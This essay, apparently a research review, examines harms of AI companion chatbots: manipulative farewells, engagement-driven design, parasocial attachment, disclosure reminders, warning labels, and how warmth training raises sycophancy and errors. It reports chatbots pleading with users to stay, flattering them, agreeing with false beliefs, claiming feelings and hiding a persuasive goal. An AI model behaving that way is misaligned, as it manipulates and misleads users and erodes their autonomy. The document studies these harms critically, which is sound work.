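Attempts to count dark patterns face the same difficulty. *AI Watchdog* reports that the DarkBench test found them in about half of conversations across 14 models. The seriousness of this result depends on what the test counted, and the result does not show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use.

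### Manipulation that nobody intended

A company could end up with a manipulative chatbot without intending to. Suppose a companion app tests two versions of its model on a few hundred users each. Nobody reads the goodbyes, and the company keeps version B only because people send it more messages. If the effects are as large as those in the farewell experiments, such a test could easily favour a model that hints at secrets whenever someone tries to leave.

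The general argument is that a company's income depends on how much people use its chatbot, that training and product tests select whatever prolongs use, and that attachment prolongs use. If all three claims are true, companies will tend to produce chatbots that encourage attachment and make leaving difficult, even if all their employees mean well.

A company's income depends on use when its app shows advertisements or charges for more conversation. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companion apps that limit the amount of dialogue, which lets the company sell more of it to a user in the middle of a conversation.

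The link between time spent and revenue is weaker for a general chatbot with a flat monthly fee. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who chats for hours costs the company more than one who asks a single question, though both pay the same. The company therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation, but it has a strong reason to make subscribers feel they could not manage without the chatbot, so that they renew. They may feel this way because the product is useful or because they have become unhealthily dependent on it.

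Few general chatbots depend on flat fees alone. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT shows users how many messages they have left with a better model and asks them to upgrade. Fewer than one in ten of its weekly users pay, and OpenAI has announced advertisements for the rest. Long conversations become more valuable to the company as advertisements supply more of its income.

There is much less evidence that training or product tests select for longer use. Joshi and colleagues say that developers can tune models to increase engagement, but this does not show that developers do so. De Freitas's team leaves open whether the farewells came from such tuning, from developers' instructions or from side effects of training. Language models also learn from novels and scripts in which lovers beg each other to stay, so an instruction to play an affectionate girlfriend might produce the same pleas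 even if no one tested how long users stay.

The difference between Flourish and PolyBuzz shows that a company can avoid manipulative farewells, but it doesn't explain how other companies' apps acquired them. The closest documented case of unintended selection is GPT-4o's flattery, which came from training that selected for users' approval rather than time spent, though the two are related. Researchers could test the cause directly by comparing the same model before and after training on engagement, or by examining a company's records of which versions it kept and why.

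The claim about attachment is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which time with a chatbot increases emotional reliance, which leads to more time with it. OpenAI's records of heavy voice users fit this, but the same pattern could appear if those users were already lonely. Kirk and colleagues fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so their trial could not show whether more attached participants would have chosen to talk longer. The farewell experiments show that a chatbot's display of feeling prolongs conversations with people who have barely used it, but not that users' own attachment keeps them coming back for months.

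### What the companies reply

Some critics think the manipulation is deliberate. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate for AI* calls addictive features "basically the business model for companion bots". Kentucky's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that Character.AI designed its products to attract children and put engagement ahead of their well-being. Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. The company and its partner Google settled two earlier cases over the deaths of teenagers without admitting liability, so those cases did not establish what the designers intended.

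OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This answers the charge that it tries to prolong each conversation, but dependent users also return every day, so a company cannot tell dependency from usefulness by return visits alone. OpenAI has also added a pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. Joshi and colleagues point out that its large black button is labelled "Keep chatting", while the option to leave is a line of small text reading "This was helpful".

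Companies may also be unaware of what their chatbots write. De Freitas makes this point in an article on the website of msg global, which employs one of his co-authors, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* suggests that human-like cues are so common that designers may not see them as a problem. Ignorance is a reasonable excuse at first, but a poor one once a company has read about its own app in a published study, because it can then foresee the effect even if it does not intend it.

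A company that responds only to complaints could still make things worse. The msg global article advises businesses to favor polite prompts that arouse curiosity over ones that coerce users or make them feel guilty. This would spare users the most unpleasant messages. But in the experiments, prompts that aroused curiosity kept people in the app longest, and people didn't enjoy it more or become more inclined to leave the app.

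## How these harms differ from those of older technology

A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say works much like a cliffhanger at the end of a television episode. Other harms also have precedents. Viewers have grown fond of presenters who never knew they existed, gamblers have found machines hard to leave, and ships' officers have trusted instruments that were wrong. If conversational systems only repeat these harms, earlier research gives a fair idea of what to expect.

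### Five predecessors

Horton and Wohl (1956), in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, described the bond that audiences form with television hosts who talk to the camera as if to a friend. They called it parasocial interaction because it feels face to face although the host cannot see or hear the viewer. They thought it harmless for most people, but a problem for anyone who let it replace ordinary company. They relied on observation, not experiments, according to AURA Lab's *Parasocial Interaction*. Later research confirmed that the attachment is real, and fans have grieved online for celebrities they never met. Evidence of the harm that Horton and Wohl feared has been harder to find. In 1985 Alan Rubin and colleagues found that lonely viewers of local news were no more attached to its presenters than other viewers were.

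As critics claimed, the fast play, near misses and unpredictable wins of slot machines keep a minority of players gambling until their money is gone. Psychiatrists now class gambling disorder with drug addictions. After Norway removed its slot machines in 2007, Ingeborg Lund found that people who had played them gambled less and had fewer gambling problems, with little sign that they had switched to other games.

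The evidence on social media is more mixed. Critics blame it for depression and loneliness among teenagers. Future, quoting *Scientific American*, reports that technology use "tilts the needle less than half a percent" away from feeling emotionally sound. The figure comes from research by the psychologist Amy Orben and a colleague, who found that technology use accounts for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between teenagers. That is a very weak correlation, about 0.06, though an average can hide serious harm to a few. Experiments give critics more support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks felt better, and another in which people who limited social media to 30 minutes a day became less lonely and depressed over three weeks. But participants knew they had cut back, which may have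 influenced their answers.

People worried that search engines would weaken memory and sway opinions. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember facts less well when they expect to be able to look them up, but researchers in a 2018 replication project could not reproduce one of their experiments. Biased search rankings have shifted voting preferences in experiments, though nobody has shown that they have decided an election.

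People feared that operators would stop checking automated controls. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, but the officers kept trusting the display. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers in a simulated cockpit missed problems that a usually reliable aid had failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice even when correct instruments were in view.

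### The argument from past panics

Several earlier alarms about new media now look absurd. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Orben (2020) notes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that many of today's parents would be delighted to find their children listening to radio drama.

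Comic books came next, and in 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for children's maladjustment. His work helped bring in restrictions on their contents, but teenage aggression continued, and the historian Carol Tilley later found that he had distorted his evidence. An American task force then called television violence a major contributor to violent behaviour, although earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

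Orben thinks these episodes follow a cycle. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start again with the crude question of whether the technology harms children in general. Before they have a good answer, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that.

Chatbots fit this pattern quite well. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) called the fear of generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and urged policymakers to pause new laws aimed at the technology. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that fears of AI companions isolating people or replacing their relationships often prove exaggerated. Some results in the trials already described support the sceptics. Using a warm chatbot for a month did not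 measurably harm people's social health on average, and the MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant differences between its assigned conditions. Researchers who adapt gambling questionnaires for chatbot users are also doing roughly what Preston did when she compared radio to drink.

But the history is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Orben, panics usually end because people find something newer to worry about, so the end of the radio panic does not show that Preston was wrong. A list of false alarms also leaves out the alarms that proved justified, such as those about slot machines. Orben herself thinks someone will eventually invent a truly harmful technology, and warns that it may be too entrenched to change by the time there is evidence of the harm.

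*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* notes that AI also departs from the pattern because industry leaders spread much of the alarm themselves. This applies more to warnings about extremely powerful AI than to worries about dependency, which companies selling companions have little reason to encourage.

Orben advises researchers to study the particular use that sets a technology apart, and to specify which people they mean. Critics have proposed several features that might set conversational systems apart. A feature is a difference in kind if no earlier technology had it, and a difference in degree if an earlier technology had a weaker version.

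Knox and colleagues hypothesise in detail how such features could do harm, tracing links from a cause, such as a company's interest in engagement, to a trait of the companion and then to a harm, such as reduced autonomy. They discuss four traits at length: the lack of a natural ending, the risk that a company will discontinue the product, clinging behaviour, and a tendency to make users feel protective of the companion. They drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and they call their causal claims speculative.

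Their standard of harm is also easy to meet. By their definition, a companion that benefits a user still harms him if a more responsibly designed one would have left him better off. This standard is reasonable for judging a design, but it does not show whether the user would be better off with no companion at all.

### A reply to one person

A television host who tells viewers that they deserve better is addressing all of them, whereas a chatbot can tell one user that she deserved better from her sister on Sunday and then adjust its next message to her answer. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) treats this ability to "talk back" as a key difference between AI agents and media figures. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites a review in which Liu warns against applying the word "parasocial" to chatbots uncritically, because they respond and adapt.

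*INTIMA* (2025), a test of companion-like behaviour in language models, takes the opposing view that chatbots create only an illusion of two-way communication and that the relationship remains as one-sided as a fan's. This is a good objection to calling the relationship a friendship, since the user's concern for the chatbot is presumably not returned. But messages do go both ways, and that is enough for some of the harms. For example, a chatbot can endorse a user's private suspicion about his colleagues and then, when he replies with more certainty, endorse that too, which a broadcast cannot do.

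Chatbots differ in kind from social media feeds, search engines and slot machines because they can compose an answer about the user's own life. Feeds adapt to each person, but only by selecting posts that other people wrote. Search engines respond to each query and slot machines to each press of a button, but neither composes such an answer. This difference does not necessarily make chatbots more harmful overall, because they can correct a user's particular mistake as well as endorse it.

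### A companion that seems to need its user

Knox and colleagues suggest that companions which express fear or suffering make people protective. They cite an experiment with a small humanoid robot that supports part of this. People were more likely to leave the robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off, and they often gave compassion as a reason. The larger claims, including that people might refuse to shut down a companion they believed to be dangerous, remain untested.

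Julian De Freitas, who led the research on manipulative farewells, proposes a more specific mechanism in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they want to look after someone who seems distressed. A companion that pleads with its user to stay appeals to both motives, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on more attached users, and that guilt and a sense of responsibility will help explain why some users withdraw from other people.

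Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on long-term users. Guilt explained none of the extra activity in his own farewell experiments, which counts somewhat against the theory, but those participants barely knew the chatbot.

Products that seemed to need their owners also existed before chatbots. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died if neglected, and their deaths upset children. Chatbots differ in degree, because they can plead in sentences and refer to what a user said the night before.

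### Conversations that nobody else hears

Usually, only the user and the company can read the record of a chatbot conversation, whereas anyone can watch a television broadcast and an inspector can test a slot machine. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) studied what this hides from parents by comparing posts about young people's use of AI companions, 1,489 from Reddit forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents.

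| What the post discussed | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using a companion for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or other age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues think parents mostly notice what is easy to see. Parents can see when a teenager chats for hours at night, and a sexual message stands out in the log, while a message about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the parents and teenagers came from different families. Parents may also post mainly when something has shocked them, and teenagers may prefer not to mention sexual chats.

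Privacy distinguishes chatbots from older technology only in degree, since diaries, telephone calls and private messages have always been hard for outsiders to check, and social media feeds already show each user something different. The greater change is that a chatbot, unlike a diary, replies, so it can give a teenager bad advice when no adult is there to question it.

### No natural ending

Knox and colleagues argue that a relationship with no natural ending can leave people feeling permanently responsible for it, and less free as a result. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. He had read that deleting his account would erase it.

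The evidence for this is users' accounts. A proper test would randomly assign people to a companion whose story ends or one whose story continues indefinitely, then compare how easily each group stopped using it and how they felt afterwards.

Endlessness is not new either. Soap operas run for decades, feeds have no last post, and slot machines take coins at any hour. Human friendships have no scheduled end, and Knox and colleagues accept that the endings people do face, such as death and separation, may hurt just as much. Unlike feeds and slot machines, chatbots can make users feel guilty towards them for leaving, but some Tamagotchi owners could have felt that too, so this is another difference of degree.

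### A companion that the maker can change

The grief of Replika and GPT-4o users has precedents. Owners of AIBO robot dogs in Japan held mourning ceremonies after repair services ended, and players protested when Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, a virtual pet game, in 2013. Broadcasters have always been able to cancel a series or replace its star. But an update can change the character someone is still talking to, whereas cancelling a series leaves the old episodes as they were.

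Of the four traits that Knox and colleagues discuss at length, this one has the broadest evidence from actual use. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 occasions on which companies altered, restricted or withdrew a companion. In 20 of these, users had no adequate warning. Companies made half of the changes in response to safety concerns, laws or other outside rules, so measures meant to protect users can also cause this kind of loss.

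For 19 of the events, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately, as did the emotional intensity of language about grief. Reactions were generally worse when the change removed something that had supported the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play.

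The researchers used three unrelated forums to account for wider trends, but other problems remain. They listed an event only if a companion had become completely unavailable or users were known to have reacted badly, and the second criterion made them more likely to find distress. The figures describe forums rather than individuals, so they could rise because upset people posted more and contented people posted less. Two weeks is also too short to show lasting harm. The study gives good reason to think that such changes upset communities of users, but it cannot show how many people became ill.

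Companies have long been able to withdraw products, so the difference is again one of degree. Losing a conversational product can be more personal than losing a show or game, because no one else had the same conversations.

### Friend and adviser in one product

AURA Lab gives the example of a viewer who has watched the same newsreader for years. She trusts his account of events more than a stranger's and may grieve when he retires. Affection and trust in someone's information therefore went together before chatbots. A chatbot combines them across a much wider range of subjects, from spelling and medicines to what the viewer should say to her sister.

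Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* argues that rules written for social media will not be enough for chatbots, partly because children who come for help with homework may stay to talk. It cites an experiment with a digital learning agent in which most of the children's messages were social rather than educational. The organisation is campaigning for a law, and the experiment shows that children chat with the agent but does not show that this harms them.

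People may check advice less carefully when it seems to come from a friend rather than a tool, and so combine the fan's affection with the ship's officer's misplaced trust. There is little evidence for this. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not increase the effect of flattering advice on people's judgement. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warmer chatbots were only slightly more inclined to want the chatbot's help and act on what it said.

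Most users of general chatbots also keep the roles of adviser and friend separate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they rated. Here too, the difference from older technology is one of degree, and it is smaller than critics suggest.

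The personal reply is the only difference in kind, but it strengthens several of the other differences, because a plea, a piece of advice or a shared history can now be about one particular user. Research on gambling still helps explain why people find it hard to stop, and research on automation helps explain why they forget to check a system's output. Research on television is less useful for understanding any harm that depends on what the system writes back.

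## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Disclosure means telling users that they are dealing with a machine, or telling them what its limits are. It appeals to lawmakers and companies because a company can add a notice without retraining its chatbot or removing anything users like. Disclosure takes four main forms.

| Form | Example | Harm it aims to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | A label above the chat reading "AI-generated" | Mistaking the system for a person |
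| Repeated reminder | A message every three hours that the companion is not human and cannot feel human emotion | Emotional dependency |
| Refusal to claim humanity | "No, I'm an AI", when a user sincerely asks | Deceiving someone who has begun to wonder |
| Warning about errors | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Overreliance on wrong answers |

The least controversial measure is for chatbots to refuse to claim to be human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, opposes routine reminders that a chatbot is a machine, but she told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that the law should prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are. The main difficulty is role-play. Someone who has asked a chatbot to play a detective may ask "Are you human?" as part of the story, and the chatbot has to judge whether the question is sincere.

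### The case for repeated reminders

New York already requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher interviewed in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), explains that such laws are based on the idea that people will be less likely to become too dependent on a chatbot if they remember that it is not human. This argument depends on four premises.

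1. Users forget that they are talking to a machine.
2. Their attachment rests on that mistake.
3. A reminder corrects the mistake.
4. The correction does no harm.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo challenged this reasoning in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that users often already know they are talking to a machine, that some confide in a chatbot because it is not human, and that a reminder may distress isolated users. Their article is an opinion paper that draws on earlier research, although The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* called it "a new study".

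### Do users forget?

Few people who open a chatbot mistake it for a person. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot and then asked whom they had talked to. Between 98% and 99% said it was an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label saying so. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

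People are much easier to fool when someone tells them that the machine is human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, told 359 students in Germany that they would chat with another participant. About half read answers from a language model, yet the researchers excluded only six people for doubting that the exchange was live. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so nobody could expose the machine by asking a follow-up question. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, calls systems that pass for human on social media or the telephone "counterfeit people". A notice at the start would tell their targets something they don't know, provided that the operator obeys the rule requiring it.

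Users of companion chatbots may also mistakenly believe that the chatbot has feelings. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know something is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". The woman who asks about her sister could read "This is an AI" every evening, agree with it, and still believe that the chatbot missed her. New York's reminder addresses this by adding that the companion cannot feel human emotion. But this would help only if she believed the notice over the chatbot, which might tell her the opposite a minute later.

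A few users may completely forget that they are talking to a machine, perhaps including some of the people with psychosis whom Dohnány and colleagues consider especially at risk from chatbots. Experiments on paid volunteers provide little evidence about such users. The premise that users forget is therefore false for most people, but it may be true for some of the most vulnerable.

### Attachment to a known machine

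A second study by Kleinert and colleagues tested how much closeness depends on believing that the other party is human. It covered 334 students, including some from the first study. Each answered eight personal questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The researchers told some students that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers. Students then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

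Students who believed they had a human partner averaged 4.17, and those who believed they had an AI averaged 3.72, so the belief made a modest difference. Even among students who thought they were talking to an AI, closeness rose by about one picture over the conversation.

Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, found no significant difference in how 307 people responded to dating-profile answers labelled as a human's or an AI's. The answers' perceived quality and human-likeness mattered more. Both experiments concern first impressions of a stranger, which may not predict how someone feels after months with a companion.

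Evidence about established users also supports this, though it comes from their own accounts. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo studied Replika users who formed friendships and romances with a program they knew was an AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise describes people who found emotional significance in conversations they knew were artificial. One had cried to an AI character while depressed and found comfort they "couldn't get elsewhere".

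Disclosure can do much more for a deceived user than for an attached one. Suppose a man believes that a woman he met online has been writing to him for weeks, when a program wrote every message. Telling him so would give him reason to doubt everything he has been told. A Replika subscriber already knows that she is talking to a program, though she may be wrong about whether it has feelings. She may be attached to the comfort and the nightly routine, and both remain after she reads a notice that it is a machine.

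Defenders of reminders can reply that seeing a chatbot as human-like matters even when nobody mistakes it for a person. In the 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, people who wanted to connect socially saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder might weaken these effects by making the chatbot seem less human. But the trial found no overall effect on people's relationships, and it did not randomly assign anyone to see the chatbot as more or less human. People who were already preoccupied with their relationships might have answered differently both when asked how human the chatbot seemed and when asked how it affected their dealings with others.

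### What labels change

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, added labels to the live chats about real quarrels that Cheng and colleagues had designed, using only the agreeable chatbot. They randomly assigned 2,610 people to one of four conditions:

- no banner
- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- a banner warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong
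- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. People also found it slightly less objective and were slightly less likely to want to return. Neither warning reduced the feeling of being understood and cared for.

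The warnings also did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to make amends. The paper's title slightly overstates this result. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, but their margins of error include a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's sense of being in the right. The warnings may have helped slightly, but the experiment rules out a large benefit.

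Ibrahim's team suggests that people may discount a general warning because they assume flattery works on others but not on them. The team also suggests that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a different kind of notice had a much larger effect. Their chatbot argued for a policy under instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. They randomly assigned people to see no label, a prominent AI label, or that label plus a card quoting the chatbot's instructions.

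| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only that label recalled it correctly. It most likely failed because they already knew they were talking to an AI, whereas they learned from the card what the chatbot was trying to do. The card included the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

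A companion app could similarly disclose an instruction to keep users talking. This might do more than another reminder that the companion is software, but nobody in this experiment was attached to the chatbot, so a card that weakens a political argument may not weaken a user's attachment to a companion. The disclosure would also depend on the company describing its instructions honestly. If the app learned to keep users talking during training, there might be no written instruction to disclose.

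These experiments lasted one session, so they do not test how reminders work over months of use. In a longer study, *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each reply, a second language model checked the exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and claims to human feelings. A small marker under the reply showed whether the model had found any, and users could click the marker for an explanation.

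Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of the harms AI can do, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much flattery the replies contained. With 45 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change. Unlike legal reminders, the markers responded to what the chatbot had just written. A fixed message may be easier to ignore. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings that were repeated or poorly targeted.

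### When a reminder could hurt

A reminder could help or hurt users who already know they are talking to a machine, by bringing that fact to mind. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's first objection, that users already know, can therefore be consistent with their claim that reminders can hurt, although the two seem to conflict. A widower knows that his wife is dead but would still suffer if someone told him so every three hours. Defenders of reminders can use the same reasoning, since a woman who knows it is late may still go to bed sooner if she sees a clock.

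Their second objection is that people confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them or gossip about them at school or work. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so reminding users that no human is listening could deepen the dependency the reminder is meant to prevent. This is plausible for someone with a secret, but the results from Kleinert and colleagues count somewhat against it. Students wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI. In the study where everyone believed the partner was human, students felt closer to partners who revealed more, but there was no clear link between how much students revealed and how close they felt. But these students were answering set questions for a stranger, and had less reason than a bullied teenager to prefer a listener who could not gossip.

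The third objection is that reminders could distress users. Some users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it is not a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". The user in Nguyen and colleagues' study who was sad to be "venting to an AI" had this thought while confiding in the chatbot. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius fears that reminders would make such people feel even more alone. She also told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This evidence is indirect, because a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger is probably more upsetting than a routine notice.

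Their most serious concern is that a vulnerable person might respond to a reminder by trying to leave this reality and "join" the chatbot. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed such a wish. The message does not show that a reminder prompted it.

Defenders can reply that this calls for caution about wording and timing, not for abandoning reminders. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to include them. The banner tested by Ibrahim's team left people feeling just as cared for as before, so it is unlikely to have made the average participant much lonelier. But the same result also weakens the defenders' case, because it suggests that the banner would do little to reduce attachment. It also doesn't show how an isolated person in crisis would react, which might be very different from the average.

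The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and want research on when to send them and when to pause them. They expect reminders to do less harm in conversations that are not emotionally intense. On that view, a notice when the woman opens the app would be safer than one that interrupts her while she describes the quarrel.

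This is hard to test because experiments on people in crisis would struggle to get ethical approval, and the companies hold the relevant records. A company that must send reminders anyway could randomly vary their wording and timing within the legal limit, then compare how users felt and what they did next. No user would get fewer reminders than the law requires, but the company would still need a plan for anyone who became distressed.

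### Warnings that answers may be wrong

Warnings about errors have a different purpose but a similar problem. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review published in June, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) examined 18 studies to find out how people respond to false information from AI. They were mainly interested in chatbots that answer on behalf of a company, hospital or school, but found few direct studies of these, so most of their evidence comes from similar tasks.

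A warning might change whether a patient suspects that an answer is wrong, whether she checks it against another source, and whether she acts on it. She can be suspicious without checking, or check and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, and few measured suspicion or checking separately.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students took its advice on a diagnosis. Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

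A warning can also make people too suspicious. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. If nine answers in 100 are wrong and a warning leads someone to reject 20 of the 100 at random, she will reject about two wrong answers and about 18 right ones.

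More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people rely less on wrong answers, whereas explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think sources help by making answers easier to check. This helps only if people open the links, and in Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, broken links raised trust as much as working ones.

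A company can also undermine its own warning by advertising the chatbot as reliable. If an airline's chatbot often gets refund rules wrong, a specific warning and a link to the policy beside every answer about refunds would probably work better than the same disclaimer under every answer. But none of the studies in the review compared riskier topics with safer ones, so nobody yet knows how much more carefully passengers would check the answers.

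## Changing how systems behave and how they are used

A notice tells users about a chatbot but doesn't change how it behaves. Developers can also change what the chatbot writes, use other software to check its conversations, or change how people use it. Suppose the woman types, "My sister hasn't rung for three weeks. You're the only one I can talk to." The chatbot could answer in several ways.

| Style | Possible reply |
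|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | "I'm so glad you have me. I've been thinking about you all day, and I'd never go quiet on you like she has." |
| Cold | "Family disputes are common. You can contact your sister or wait for her to contact you." |
| Warm but bounded | "Three weeks is a long time to wait for a call. I've only heard your side, so I can't say why she's gone quiet. Is there someone who knows you both? We could also work out what you'd say if you rang her." |

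In the relationship-seeking reply, the chatbot claims thoughts it presumably never had and compares itself favourably with her sister, which could both deceive her and deepen her dependency. The cold reply avoids both risks, but she may feel brushed off and move to a more affectionate app. In the warm but bounded reply, the chatbot takes her loneliness seriously, admits what it doesn't know and directs her towards other people. This reply is also the hardest to train a model to write.

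### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the experiment on warning labels, showed this with two colleagues at Oxford in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

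The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The gap usually grew when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

| What the message contained | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
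| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate analyses, so the small differences between the last three mean little. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the average for plain questions. In one example, a user wrote that they felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed with the claim.

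To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from three points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. The warm models apparently kept their knowledge but used it less when a correct answer meant contradicting someone. One possible reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn from what people write.

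The experiment used a simple training method, and large companies may have better ones. It also tested mostly factual questions, whereas the woman wants advice about a quarrel. Asking for warmth in the model's standing instructions did less damage than training the model to be warm, but it still raised errors by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief.

Making the chatbot colder would make it less engaging to users, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together during training, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test either idea.

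### Training against flattery

Anthropic has tried a version of training on better examples. It found that Claude responded sycophantically in 9% of conversations where people asked for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Its researchers identified situations where this tended to happen and generated artificial training examples from them. Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

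This is encouraging because flattery discourages apologies most in these conversations. But Anthropic measured its own model, and two versions of a model differ in more ways than one batch of training examples. The figures also don't show whether users made better decisions.

Such training could make a chatbot too critical. Sometimes the woman is right and her sister has behaved badly, and a chatbot that finds fault with her anyway is no more accurate than one that flatters her. A test that only penalizes agreement would reward that chatbot. A better test would include disputes in which the user was right and check whether the model could distinguish them from those in which the user was wrong.

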